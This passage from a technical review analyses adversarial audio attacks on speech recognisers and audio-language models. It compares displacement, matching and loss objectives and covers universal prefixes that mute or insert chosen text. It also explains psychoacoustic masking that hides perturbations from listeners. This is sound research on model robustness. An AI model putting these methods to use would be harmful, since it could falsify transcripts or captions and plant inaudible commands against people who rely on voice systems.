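Displacement then means making ‖Jδ‖ as large as possible. Under an energy limit, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε, linear algebra gives the exact answer. The singular value decomposition provides a set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in the audio, each with a gain σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, such that a perturbation along vᵢ moves the features by σᵢ times its own size. The resulting feature movements are also perpendicular to one another. If δ has the component aᵢ along vᵢ, then:

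‖Jδ‖² = σ₁²a₁² + σ₂²a₂² + …, with a₁² + a₂² + … ≤ ε²

A perturbation with a given energy moves the features farthest when it lies entirely along the first direction, v₁. The best perturbation is therefore δ = ε·v₁ or δ = −ε·v₁, and either one moves the features by ε·σ₁. The random start determines which one the attack finds.

PGD can find this direction without computing J. For a linear encoder, the gradient is 2JᵀJδ, so a large step followed by rescaling to the energy limit replaces δ with a rescaled JᵀJδ. Repeating this is the power method, a standard way to find the top singular direction. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proved the connection between PGD and the power method when the objective is a distance between an image classifier's output scores on clean and perturbed inputs. In the paper's experiments,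 adversarial perturbations lined up with the dominant singular directions.

For example, let J = diag(3, 1), so that a change to the first sample moves the first feature three times as far as an equal change to the second sample moves the second feature. With an energy limit of 0.1, PGD might start from (0.06, 0.08). Multiplying by JᵀJ = diag(9, 1) and rescaling gives (0.099, 0.015), and another round gives (0.100, 0.002). The second sample had more energy at the start, but almost all of it is now in the first.

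Whisper's encoder turns 30 seconds of audio, or 480,000 samples, into 1,920,000 numbers, so its Jacobian J would have about 920 billion entries. The attack can compute the gradient with one forward and one backward pass, without storing any of those entries.

The linear approximation holds only over a limited range. Roth and colleagues studied networks made of linear pieces, for which it is exact until the input crosses into another piece. Speech encoders with attention layers have no such pieces, so it is not exact for them. Sabour and colleagues tested linearity by matching features in a linear copy of the network. These perturbations left at least 80% of the distance to the guide, while ordinary optimisation could halve the distance even at the second convolutional layer.

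### A large shift that changes nothing

Displacement relies on large changes in the features also changing the output. This can fail in the same small encoder. Suppose its output layer uses only the second feature, and the energy limit is again 0.1.

| Objective | Perturbation | Shift in the features | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | (0.1, 0) | (0.3, 0) | 0 |
| Recognition loss | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) | 0.1 |

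An attack that maximizes displacement uses its whole budget on the first feature, which moves three times as far as the second for the same budget. Only the second feature affects the output, so the recognition loss has no gradient with respect to the first, and an attack on that loss uses its whole budget on the second. If the transcript changes once the second feature has moved by 0.05, the recognition-loss attack needs only half its budget, whereas the displacement attack fails at any budget.

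According to Jin and colleagues, speech representations often carry information about the speaker as well as the sound and the meaning. A transcript does not need the speaker information, so a displacement attack could use much of its budget making one voice resemble another without changing the words. In a deep recogniser, some of the distortion would probably still affect the transcript, because later layers mix the features. On WavLM, distorting the features even caused more errors than raising the CTC loss.

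The displacement attack also depends on how the features are scaled. Suppose an engineer multiplies the second feature by 10 and divides the output layer's weight on it by 10. The recogniser gives the same output for every recording, but J is now diag(3, 10). The displacement attack switches to perturbing the second sample and changes the output by 0.1, as much as the recognition-loss attack does. The strength of the displacement attack therefore depends partly on internal scales that have no effect on the transcript.

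Replacing the energy limit with a limit on the largest change does not remove the problem, because in a real encoder the same samples affect many features. It appears to remove the problem for J = diag(3, 1) because each sample has its own limit and the best perturbation changes both by 0.1. Suppose instead that the first feature is 3(δ₁ + δ₂)/√2 and the second is (δ₁ − δ₂)/√2. With a limit of 0.1 per sample, maximizing displacement gives (0.1, 0.1), which moves the first feature by 0.42 and the second not at all. Maximizing the recognition loss gives (0.1, −0.1) or its opposite, which moves the second feature by 0.14.

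Tests on image classifiers show a similar mismatch. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, used 64 images to find one perturbation that strongly changed a hidden layer's output for all of them. They then added it to 50,000 other images and counted how often the predicted label changed. No pixel changed by more than 10 out of 255. The table shows their results for four layers of the network VGG-19, from earliest to latest. The singular value is the layer's gain in the perturbation's direction, under the norms they used.

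| Layer | Singular value | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer | 785 | 60% |
| Block 3, first convolution | 1,275 | 33% |
| Block 3, second convolution | 1,601 | 50% |
| Block 3, third convolution | 3,064 | 52% |

The layer with the smallest gain gave the most effective perturbation, so an attacker can't choose a layer by how far its features move. This is consistent with the linear analysis, which compares directions within one layer, because gains at different layers are in different units. Khrulkov and Oseledets found that early layers generally worked better, while Sabour and colleagues found the opposite for matching. A possible reason is that matching requires reaching one particular point, which is easier after the network has discarded detail, whereas displacement only has to disrupt information that later layers need.

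### What a close match guarantees

If the adversarial audio's features exactly match the guide's at the chosen layer, the recogniser gives both the same transcript, because the later layers receive the same input. This holds only if those layers have no other access to the audio. The transcript will include any mistakes the recogniser makes on the guide.

Small perturbation budgets rarely allow an exact match, but a near match can be enough. If the CTC model's output layer is linear, one can calculate how close is close enough. Suppose the guide's letter has a raw score 2 higher than its strongest rival at some frame, and the difference between their weight vectors has length 4. An error of size r in the features can then reduce the lead by at most 4r, so the guide's letter still scores higher if r is below 0.5. If a similar condition holds against every rival at every frame, greedy decoding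 gives the guide's text.

The matching objective does not enforce this condition, because it adds up the errors over all frames. Over 250 frames, a seemingly small average squared error of 0.01 adds up to 2.5. If all of it falls in one frame, the error there is √2.5, or about 1.6, which is more than three times what the example allows. CTC models often put a letter in a single frame, so a large error in that frame can remove the letter from the transcript.

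Even a large reduction in the distance to the guide's features may not change the text. In the encoder with J = diag(3, 1), suppose the guide's features differ from the original's by (0.27, 0.09), and the text changes once the second feature has moved by 0.06. With an energy limit of 0.1, the closest match is at δ ≈ (0.084, 0.054). The distance to the guide falls by 86%, from 0.285 to 0.040, but the text stays the same because the second feature has moved by only 0.054. An attack on the recognition loss could have moved that feature by 0.1, enough to change the text.

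Sabour and colleagues' 95% success rate is encouraging for feature matching, but a transcript is a stricter test than a single label. If each of the 31 characters in "the train to leeds is cancelled" independently had a 95% chance of being right, the whole sentence would be right about 20% of the time. That 20% is only a rough estimate, because speech recognition errors are not independent. A matched recording may well produce many of the guide's words without producing the exact sentence.

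One remedy is to use matching alongside the recognition loss. Jin and colleagues minimise the sum:

L(x + δ, t) + β · [1 − cos(E(x + δ), E(g))]

Here L is the whole loss of an existing attack with target text t, g is a recording of somebody saying t, and E is a layer of a separate speech encoder. They set β to 180, so the second term can range from 0 to 360. The first term keeps the target text in the objective, at least for the model that computes it. On other recognisers, they counted an attack as successful if more than half the characters differed from the original transcript, so their success rates measure how often the attack disrupted the transcript, not how often it produced t.

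## When does a feature objective work better than the recognition loss?

In published comparisons, feature displacement works better than the recognition loss when the attacker will accept any wrong transcript, most clearly when one perturbation has to work on many recordings. Attackers who want a specific transcript still mostly use the recognition loss. There is only about one study for each kind of task, and a longer search for perturbations might reverse some of the results.

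With the same model and perturbation budget, attacks using either objective search the same set of perturbations. A feature objective therefore can't reach any perturbation that the recognition loss can't, but its search may end at one that causes more word errors. This may happen because the recognition loss is a poor measure of word errors, or because gradient steps on that loss get stuck below its maximum. Computing the recognition loss of both final perturbations would help distinguish these explanations. If the loss is higher for the feature attack's perturbation, the recognition-loss search stopped short of the maximum.

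### One recording at a time

In speaker identification, attacking the output loss worked better than matching features at every depth. Travers and colleagues tested this with 1,000 recordings on Vggvox, which picks one of 2,484 speakers, so their result does not concern transcripts. They measured how far accuracy fell at each limit on the largest change to a sample. PGD with 100 steps on the classification loss needed less distortion than matching even the deepest layer to cause the same drop in accuracy.

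Matching the spectrogram makes the audio resemble the guide because a spectrogram leaves out little except phase, the position of each frequency's wave within its cycle. The perturbation therefore has to remove the original speech and add the guide's. The simplest such perturbation is g − x. If the two recordings are unrelated and equally loud, it is about 1.4 times the size of x, which gives an SNR of −3 decibels. Keeping the original's phases would make the perturbation somewhat smaller, but the attack would still have to remove every strong frequency that the guide lacks.

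The comparison put matching at an unnecessary disadvantage. Any wrong speaker counted as a success, and the PGD attack aimed for that, while matching had to imitate one particular guide. Targeting PGD at the guide's speaker label would have been fairer. The result shows that matching is inefficient when any error will do, but it is weaker evidence of how matching compares with PGD when the attacker wants one particular output.

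Travers and colleagues then went back to the classification loss to cause the errors and used the feature distance to help hide the attack, adding a term that kept the spectrogram close to the original's. With accuracy reduced to 40%, the added term halved the change in the spectrogram and increased the change in the waveform by only a quarter.

In a speech recognition experiment on WavLM by Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues, displacing the model's features added more than twice as many word errors as using the CTC loss. The attack displaced the features of the last Transformer block after its layer norm, a step that rescales each vector to a standard length. The CTC output layer computes its letter scores from these vectors, so no later block could reduce the displacement.

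The rescaling may also explain why displacement did so well, though this is untested. Before the layer norm's learned scaling, a vector of d features has a squared length of d, so the squared distance between two such vectors is at most 4d. The objective averages over all frames and features, so in a five-second clip with 250 frames, one frame can add at most 4/250, or 0.016, to the score. To raise the score further, the attack has to disturb other frames, and so probably other words. The CTC loss has no such cap and can keep rising as a single letter becomes less probable.

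### One prefix for many recordings

Liu and colleagues tried a harder task, finding one short prefix per recogniser that would spoil the transcript of any speech after it. They trained the prefixes on LibriSpeech's development recordings and tested them on its test recordings. One version raised the recognition loss, measured against the recogniser's own transcript of the clean recording. The other displaced the encoder's features. The table gives the WER for the five models on which they compared the two versions.

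| Recogniser | Recognition loss | Encoder displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper base | 99.6% | 100.1% |
| Whisper medium | 98.9% | 102.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 16.4% | 103.4% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 7.5% | 101.3% |
| Omnilingual ASR, 300M, LLM-style decoder | 44.2% | 181.1% |

The two objectives were nearly equal on Whisper base and medium. On the other three models, only displacement ruined the transcripts.

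Liu and colleagues argue that the recognition loss has no fixed target, because the correct text differs between recordings. This can't be the whole explanation, since the clean features differ between recordings too. The recognition loss also worked in another version of their attack, even though the target text still varied with each recording. In that version, the prefix had to insert a chosen phrase before an otherwise correct transcript, and the phrase appeared at the start of 92% to 100% of transcripts, depending on the model. That task is easier in one respect, because the recogniser would have written most of the target text anyway.

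Teacher forcing may be part of the problem, because it means that an early mistake that would cause errors in the rest of the transcript raises the loss only a little. One reason Liu and colleagues give for using displacement is that it changes the features the decoder reads through cross-attention at every step.

Tuning is another possible cause. The final untargeted prefixes used a learning rate of 0.001 for some models and 0.01 for others, so the best setting evidently varied. The appendix that compares the two objectives lists no separate settings for the recognition loss. Each result also comes from a single prefix, so a poor result on large-v3 could reflect a failed search rather than a bad objective.

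### A fixed wrong text as an alternative

An attacker who will accept any error can choose one wrong text as the target for all recordings, so that the target doesn't change from one recording to the next. The muting prefixes of Raina and colleagues and of Wong and Shen use the end-of-text token as this target, and they worked on recordings outside the training set.

On the smaller Whisper models, displacement shows no visible advantage over muting, which uses a token loss with a fixed target. Raina and colleagues' muting prefixes emptied nearly every transcript on models up to the medium size, a WER of about 100%. Liu and colleagues' untargeted prefixes also produced WERs of about 100%. They were slightly shorter, at half a second, and had the same limit of 0.02 per sample.

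The case for displacement is stronger on large-v3 and turbo, but targeting a fixed text can work there too. Liu and colleagues trained targeted prefixes that made large-v3 output exactly one chosen sentence for 84% of recordings, and turbo for 96%. An unrelated sentence that is shorter than the speech gives a WER of about 100%, so the average WER must have been at least roughly 84% on large-v3 and 96% on turbo. The untargeted recognition loss reached only 16% and 8%.

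However, these targeted prefixes had much larger budgets. They lasted three seconds on large-v3 and two on turbo, with a limit of 0.05 per sample. Their largest possible ℓ₂ norm, ε√n, was about six times that of the half-second untargeted prefixes for large-v3 and five times for turbo. A muting prefix trained on large-v3 with the smaller budget would show whether displacement is needed or a fixed target is enough.

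### What a WER of 100% hides

Displacement gave WERs between 99.7% and 103.4% on all six Whisper models that Liu and colleagues tested, close to the 100% that empty transcripts would score. The two Omnilingual models with LLM-style decoders scored 181% and 151%, so they inserted at least 81 and 51 words for every 100 words spoken. Liu and colleagues expect displacement to push the WER well above 100% in encoder-decoder models generally, but they saw this only on the two Omnilingual models.

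A Whisper transcript with a WER of 100% can still contain text. In an example from Nafez and colleagues' own attack, a Portuguese sentence about a late train became a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching. Seven wrong words replaced ten correct ones, which counts as seven substitutions and three deletions, or a WER of 100%. For someone reading captions, this is worse than a blank caption because the false text is fluent and shows no sign of an error.

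The type of error also depends on the architecture. Nafez and colleagues found that Whisper's errors under attack were mostly insertions, either from repetition loops or from unrelated text, and that its WER reached 164% on Arabic. CTC models mostly substituted and deleted words, but their WER could still exceed 100% when they broke a word into several malformed pieces. If Liu and colleagues' prefixes had often sent Whisper into long loops, its average WER would probably have been further above 100%. Separate counts of insertions, deletions and empty transcripts would show which errors the prefixes caused.

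Liu and colleagues tested the five CTC models only on the inserted-phrase task, where the success rate was between 94% and 99.9%. They trained 29 prefixes, one on each of 13 recognisers for that task and one on each of the eight non-CTC recognisers for each of the targeted and untargeted tasks. The average success rate of 93.4% for chosen transcripts therefore does not include CTC models.

Liu and colleagues argue that a prefix has only a local effect on a CTC model, because the model chooses the symbol at each frame independently. If so, it would be easy to add words at the start but hard to damage the rest of the transcript. However, a Transformer encoder mixes information across the whole recording before the CTC layer, so the argument needs testing. The evidence that displacement works well on CTC models comes from WavLM, where the perturbation covered the speech itself.

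### A wider comparison outside transcription

Hussain and colleagues compared six objectives on VideoLLAMA2, which answers questions about videos using their pictures and sound. For each objective, they optimised one ten-second perturbation over a set of training clips, repeating it for longer audio, and measured what share of the model's correct answers became wrong. The training clips came from AVQA, a collection of everyday scenes. Music-AVQA contains musical performances. The last column is a version of SNR that ignores differences in overall volume.

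| Objective | AVQA answers changed | Music-AVQA answers changed | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output loss on the correct answer | 10% | 11% | −11.5 dB |
| Displacement of encoder features | 89% | 13% | −1.8 dB |
| More attention to the audio | 56% | 10% | 0.3 dB |
| Less attention to the video | 19% | 8% | −1.0 dB |
| Random attention | 17% | 10% | 0.05 dB |
| Displacement of later hidden states | 15% | 10% | 0.6 dB |
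| All six together | 96% | 14% | −6.2 dB |

The encoder objective did far better than the output loss on AVQA, even though the output-loss perturbation was much louder. The order was the same when Hussain and colleagues trained on Music-AVQA, with 89% for encoder displacement and 17% for the output loss. But displacing the encoder's features was not enough to make a perturbation work on unfamiliar kinds of sound. The encoder perturbation trained on music changed only 2% of the answers on AVQA, and the one trained on AVQA changed only 13% on music.

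The gap between 89% and 10% is also weaker evidence about the objectives than it appears, because the output loss's success rate varied enormously when Hussain and colleagues used other training sets and numbers of updates.

| Training clips | Updates | Answers changed by the output loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 372,000 | 87% |
| 2,000 | 300,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 2% |
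| 10,000 | 200,000 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 93% |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 2% |
| 20,000 | 400,000 | 74% |

The main comparison used the run with 2,000 clips. The longest run reached 93%, above the encoder objective's 89%. Hussain and colleagues conclude that long optimisation matters more than a large training set. The table broadly supports this, but the conclusion doesn't explain the 10% run, which had more updates than the runs that reached 64% and 79%. They also report that success rates were sensitive to the random starting conditions, so the 10% run may have been unlucky.

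The encoder objective's results also varied. In a separate test that ran until the training loss stopped improving, it changed 74% of answers at the largest budget and 49% at the smallest. A fair comparison would need several runs of each objective, with the same budget and enough steps for both to level off. On the present evidence, optimizing displacement may produce a strong perturbation sooner without producing a stronger one in the end.

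These results have limited bearing on transcription. An attack on a multiple-choice question needs to change one answer, and the model can also use the video. The perturbations were also extremely loud for speech attacks. Their limits were between 0.3 and 1.0 per sample, 15 to 50 times the limit of 0.02 for Liu and colleagues' untargeted prefixes. The encoder perturbation, at −1.8 decibels, had 1.5 times the energy of the original sound, and the output-loss perturbation had 14 times. Hussain and colleagues tested Whisper only with perturbations computed on VideoLLAMA2, so those results concern transfer.

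### When the attacker wants a particular text

To make a model output a chosen transcript, Liu and colleagues used the CTC loss on CTC models and cross-entropy on models with decoders. For Whisper, they gave the first token extra weight, as Olivier and Raj had done. The prefixes produced the exact target for 84% to 99.6% of recordings, with the lowest rate on Whisper large-v3 and the highest on Whisper small.

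The inserted-phrase task shows how much control a text loss allows. The target text was the chosen phrase followed by the recogniser's transcript of the clean recording, so the loss penalised changes to the speaker's own words. Liu and colleagues then removed the phrase and measured the WER of the remaining text against that clean transcript, which was 1% to 4% on the CTC and Omnilingual models and 10% to 21% on Whisper. Displacement would be unsuitable for this task because it rewards any change to the features, including changes that corrupt the words the attacker wants to keep.

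Feature matching could in principle produce a chosen text, but Liu and colleagues did not try it. Matching would be especially awkward for a universal prefix, because a short prefix would have to make the speech after it match the guide's features, whatever that speech's length and content. A text loss only requires the decoder to write the target and stop, regardless of the features of the speech after the prefix.

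Feature matching is more plausible for a single recording, where the perturbation can cover all the speech. Travers and colleagues' result counts against it, but that result comes from speaker identification and an unequal comparison. The preference for the recognition loss on single recordings therefore rests more on the argument that it measures the target text directly than on an experiment with recognisers. A useful experiment would choose the target sentence first, record someone saying it as the guide, and compare the two objectives' exact-match rates at the same SNR.

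### When there is no transcript

Anyone who can run the recogniser can use its output on the clean recording in place of a human transcript, as Liu and colleagues did, which makes the lack of a transcript a less compelling reason to use features. If the recogniser gets only a few percent of words wrong, its output is almost the same as the human transcript. On difficult recordings, its output is a less reliable substitute, because moving away from a wrong word can correct it. Displacement has a similar weakness, since it moves away from the clean features whether or not they led to the right words.

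Feature displacement remains the practical objective for attacking an encoder with no text output. With such an encoder, the attacker can measure how far the features moved, but can count word errors only on a recogniser built from the encoder or trained separately.

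## How is the perturbation kept from being heard?

An attacker can keep the perturbation quiet overall or put it where the speech masks it. The first approach requires only a limit on the perturbation's size, while the second allows a louder perturbation but requires a model of hearing. Published perturbation sizes for the two approaches are hard to compare because researchers use several scales. Two of these scales use decibels, but their values can differ by 20 dB for the same audio.

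### One perturbation on several scales

For example, a three-second clip might have 48,000 samples, a root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude of 0.05 and a peak of 0.5. At an SNR of 30 decibels, the perturbation's RMS amplitude is smaller than the clip's by a factor of 10^(30/20), or 31.6. That makes it 0.00158, about 52 steps of a 16-bit sample. Multiplying by √48,000 gives ‖δ‖₂ = 0.346.

None of these numbers fixes the largest change to a single sample, on which Carlini and Wagner's peak measure, also in decibels, depends:

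dBₓ(δ) = 20·log₁₀(max|δᵢ| / max|xᵢ|)

(Their printed version omits the absolute values, which are needed because negative samples have no logarithm.) The table compares two perturbations of the example clip with equal energy.

| Measure | Every sample at the limit | All the energy in 1% of the samples |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square amplitude | 0.00158 | 0.00158 |
| ‖δ‖₂ | 0.346 | 0.346 |
| SNR | 30 dB | 30 dB |
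| Largest change | 0.00158 (52 steps) | 0.0158 (518 steps) |
| Peak measure | −50 dB | −30 dB |

Converting between the two decibel scales requires the crest factor, C, of both signals, which is the peak divided by the root-mean-square amplitude, in decibels:

SNR = −dBₓ(δ) − C(x) + C(δ)

The example clip has a crest factor of 20 decibels. A perturbation with every sample at the limit has a crest factor of 0 decibels, and normally distributed random noise of this length has one of about 13. If Carlini and Wagner's recordings resembled this clip, their average of −31 decibels would correspond to an SNR of 11 decibels for a perturbation at the limit and 24 for one resembling the noise. Mistaking the average for an SNR of 31 would therefore make the perturbation seem much quieter than it was. Their claim that the altered audio is over 99.9% similar to the original probably comes from squaring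 the peak amplitude ratio, since −31 decibels is a ratio of 2.8%, and the square of that is about 0.08%.

The drawback of a fixed ε is that it ignores the recording's volume. Doubling the clip's amplitude while keeping ε at 0.00158 raises the SNR by 6 decibels. Saving the clip in 16-bit format also limits how small a useful perturbation can be, because rounding removes any change smaller than half a step. In this clip, an evenly spread perturbation with an SNR much above 70 decibels would vanish.

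In their comparison of architectures, Olivier and Raj define SNR as log₁₀(20‖x‖₂/‖δ‖₂), but the factor of 20 should be outside the logarithm. For the example clip, their formula gives 2.8 instead of 30. Their formula for the budget, ε = ‖x‖₂/10^(SNR/20), is correct, so the mistake probably did not affect their experiments. They estimate that noise becomes imperceptible at an SNR between 30 and 40 decibels, but warn that human perception does not follow such measures closely.

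### Why equal size does not mean equal audibility

Because SNR is an average over the whole recording, a perturbation can be audible at some moments even when the SNR is high. Suppose the example clip contains a pause in which the room's background noise has a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.0005. A perturbation at a constant 0.00158 is 10 decibels louder than that background, so a listener may hear a hiss in the pause even though the clip's SNR is 30 decibels.

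Zhang, Yan and colleagues, in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*, asked 20 volunteers to compare two noisy versions of each recording with the original. One version had random noise at a constant level. The other had random noise in proportion to the amplitude of each audio sample, so the noise faded in the pauses. Both had the same peak noise level. At three noise settings, the volunteers chose the proportional version as closer to the original in 96% to 100% of comparisons.

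Matching the peaks exaggerates the effect. On a clip with a crest factor of 20 decibels, proportional noise has 20 decibels less energy than constant noise with the same peak. The volunteers may therefore have preferred proportional noise partly because it had much less energy. A comparison at equal SNR would have isolated the effect of timing.

Zhang and colleagues based an attack on this observation, replacing the single limit ε with one for each sample, |δᵢ| ≤ B·|xᵢ|. The projection is still simple clipping. The new limit leaves almost no perturbation in silences and guarantees an SNR of at least −20·log₁₀(B), or 20 decibels for B = 0.1. They describe the method as easier to implement than masking, since it needs no model of hearing.

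Frequency matters as well as timing. The quietest sound that a person can hear in silence, called the threshold in quiet, varies greatly with pitch. A standard approximation, with f in kilohertz, is:

T(f) = 3.64·f^(−0.8) − 6.5·exp(−0.6·(f − 3.3)²) + 0.001·f⁴

The threshold of hearing in quiet is about 23 decibels at 100 hertz, 3 at 1,000 hertz and −5 at 3,300 hertz. Noise at 3,300 hertz can therefore be audible at a level 28 decibels lower than noise at 100 hertz, but a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) counts the energy at both frequencies equally.

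### Computing a masking threshold

A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 compression uses this effect, called masking, to discard parts of a recording that listeners would not hear. An attacker can use it to hide the perturbation by adding it at frequencies where the speech will mask it.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, compute the masking threshold from the clean recording alone:

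1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, each starting 512 samples after the last, and compute the strength of every frequency in each window. Shift the levels so that the strongest component is at 96 decibels.
2. Find the maskers. A masker is a peak in the spectrum that exceeds the threshold in quiet and is the strongest component within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands, within which sounds interfere strongly with one another.
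3. For each masker, calculate how loud another sound could be at every other frequency and still go unheard.
4. Add up the power of all these individual thresholds and the threshold in quiet. The total, converted back to decibels, is the masking threshold θ for that window.

In the third step, the individual threshold for a masker of level P at b Bark starts at P − 6.025 − 0.275b, somewhat below the masker's own level. It falls by 27 decibels per Bark towards lower frequencies and, if P is above 40, by 27 − 0.37·(P − 40) decibels per Bark towards higher frequencies. Loud sounds therefore mask much further upwards than downwards.

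For example, an 80-decibel masker at 1,000 hertz (about 8.5 Bark) hides sounds of up to 72 decibels at its own frequency, 59 decibels one Bark higher (about 1,170 hertz) and 45 decibels one Bark lower (about 850 hertz). A 50-decibel component of the perturbation would therefore be inaudible at 1,170 hertz but audible at 850 hertz, unless another masker hid it there.

Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a pure tone. This is cautious, because noise-like sounds mask more strongly, and it keeps the threshold lower than it might be. The threshold could still be too high for two reasons. Each window lasts 128 milliseconds, long enough to contain both a vowel and part of the pause before it, so the threshold may permit unmasked noise in the pause. The 96-decibel reference also assumes a playback volume, which the file does not determine. Turning up the volume makes the perturbation louder but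 does not change the listener's threshold in quiet.

### First reach the target, then lower the audibility

The threshold enters the attack as a penalty. Let p(k) be the perturbation's level at frequency k, after the same shift in decibels as the clean recording. The penalty for one window is the average excess over the threshold:

ℓ_θ = average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

If the perturbation has levels of 30, 42, 50 and 20 decibels at four frequencies where the thresholds are 45, 40, 45 and 25, the excesses are 0, 2, 5 and 0, and the penalty is their average, 1.75. A component below its threshold adds nothing to the penalty, even if it is only just below.

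Qin and colleagues optimised a version of this formula that compares powers instead of decibels, because logarithms made the gradients unstable. An excess of 3 decibels over a threshold of 60 then counts 1,000 times as much as the same excess over a threshold of 30. The optimiser therefore mainly reduces excesses in the loud parts of the spectrum and may leave small ones in quiet parts, which could be one reason why some listeners still heard the perturbation.

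Minimising the recognition loss and the penalty together from the start was difficult, because a large perturbation is hard to bring under the threshold while it also has to produce the target. Qin and colleagues therefore split the search into two stages.

The first stage ignores masking. It takes 1,000 sign steps with projection under Carlini and Wagner's shrinking limit, which starts at 2,000 sixteen-bit steps (0.061 on the scale from −1 to 1). The second stage starts from the resulting perturbation, removes the limit on individual samples, and minimises the sum

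L(x + δ, t) + α · ℓ_θ

over 4,000 further iterations. The weight α starts at 0.05. Every 20 iterations, the attack raises α by a fifth if the recogniser outputs the target. Every 50 iterations, it lowers α by a fifth if the recogniser does not. The perturbation thus becomes less audible until it is about to lose the target, and then the target takes priority again. Without a projection, the second stage is no longer PGD, and its masking threshold is a preference that the perturbation may exceed.

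They attacked Lingvo, a recogniser modelled on Listen, Attend and Spell, using 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings and 1,000 target sentences, each about as long as the sentence it replaced. All 1,000 attacks produced the exact target. By comparison, Lingvo had transcribed only 58.6% of the clean recordings without any error. Masking also lowers the SNR only slightly. When Olivier and Raj ran this attack on their seven models, the results were almost identical to those of the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, and the SNRs differed by at most 3 decibels.

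Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people for the listening test through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded three who failed questions with obvious answers. Each participant wore headphones and did 20 tasks from one of three experiments. The table compares the masked attack with Carlini and Wagner's attack on the same sentences.

| Question | Clean recording | Carlini-Wagner attack | Masked attack |
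|---|---|---|---|
| Does this recording contain noise? ("yes") | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Which of these two sounds more natural? (chose the clean one over the attack) | 50% expected | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two identical? ("yes", compared with the clean one) | 85% | 24% | 76% |

Masking clearly helped. People who heard a single recording rarely noticed anything, and the difference between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant. But when participants could compare a recording with the clean version, they picked out the clean version 66% of the time. If they guessed whenever they heard no difference, they must have heard one in 32% of comparisons, since 0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66. The same calculation gives 64% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. "Imperceptible" is therefore too strong a word for these recordings, although someone who never hears the original will probably not suspect them.

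### Other ways of using the threshold

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) had already used masking in targeted attacks on a different type of recogniser, a hybrid model from the Kaldi toolkit, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*. In this model, a neural network estimates the probabilities of small units of sound, and a separate search turns these into words. Gradients are computed from the sound units, not from the text, so the attacker must first choose a target unit for each frame.

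The attack scaled the gradient using the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression, without adding a penalty to the loss. At each time and frequency, it calculated how far the perturbation was below the threshold. It reduced the gradient as this margin shrank and set it to zero where no margin remained. A parameter λ allowed the perturbation to exceed the threshold by a given number of decibels. The table shows the results on speech after 500 iterations. The last column covers only successful examples.

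| Permitted excess, λ | WER against target | Average excess over threshold | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds used | 2.1% | 10.1 dB | 15.9 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB | 17.9 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB | 21.8 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB | 19.4 dB |

(The formula printed for the excess has its sign reversed and would measure unused room instead, but the explanation beside it makes the meaning clear.)

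A stricter limit made the noise less audible and the attack less accurate. Even at λ = 0, the perturbation exceeded the threshold on average, because changing one frequency also affects its neighbours. The SNR did not track the estimated audibility, as the strictest setting had a lower SNR than the 20-decibel one. Average WERs were high, but in a separate test with up to 5,000 iterations per recording, every setting succeeded on at least 91 of 100 recordings. Music masked the perturbation better than speech did. At λ = 0, the perturbation in music exceeded the threshold by an average of 2.0 decibels.

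Schönherr and colleagues ran two listening tests in a soundproof chamber with headphones. In the first, 22 people typed what they heard. Their WER was 12.59% on original recordings and 12.61% on altered ones, and nobody understood any of the hidden sentences. This shows that the perturbation did not interfere with comprehension, but the test did not measure whether people could hear it.

The second was a MUSHRA test, a standard format in which listeners rate several versions of a recording from 0 to 100 against the original. The versions include a hidden copy of the original and a deliberately poor one, which here was an attack without hearing thresholds. Three of the 30 listeners were excluded under the usual criteria because they could not reliably identify the hidden original or the poor version. The rest rated the masked attacks significantly higher than the unmasked one but normally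 below the original, so the masking reduced the noise without making it inaudible. The only exception was a recording of birdsong, for which they often rated the masked attacks about as highly as the original.

A third method adds a weighted sum of the perturbation's energy to the loss, and needs no listener or hard threshold. Szurley and Kolter (2019) used it in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* to attack DeepSpeech using PGD with an energy limit. Each frequency has the weight 10^(−0.06·θ), where θ is its masking threshold in decibels. Raising the threshold by 10 decibels cuts the weight to a quarter, so the attack moves its energy towards frequencies with high masking thresholds. Unlike Qin and colleagues' penalty, this one also penalizes energy below the threshold. Its weights depend only on the clean recording, so the attacker can convert them to the time domain once instead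 of computing a Fourier transform of the perturbation at every iteration.

On 100 LibriSpeech recordings with the target "open the door", the attack always succeeded, with or without the weighting. The weighting lowered the SNR from 27.9 to 24.1 decibels, which means 2.4 times as much noise energy. Yet the average score on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality, rose from 3.3 to 4.0 on a scale from 0.5 to 4.5. (The table of results labels the unweighted attack α = 0, where the text has α = 1. The text must be right, since α multiplies the recognition loss, and α = 0 would remove the target from the objective.)

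This is good evidence that a higher SNR does not always mean better sound, at least as PESQ measures it, but weak evidence that people cannot hear the perturbation. Szurley and Kolter present the automatic score as a way to avoid listening tests, but engineers developed PESQ for telephone networks and speech codecs, whose distortions may differ from adversarial noise. PESQ also contains its own model of hearing, so an attack that optimises a different hearing model could score well on PESQ if the two models make similar mistakes.

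### What playback does to audibility

All these figures are for files that go straight into the recogniser. A perturbation that must also survive a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone is much easier to hear.

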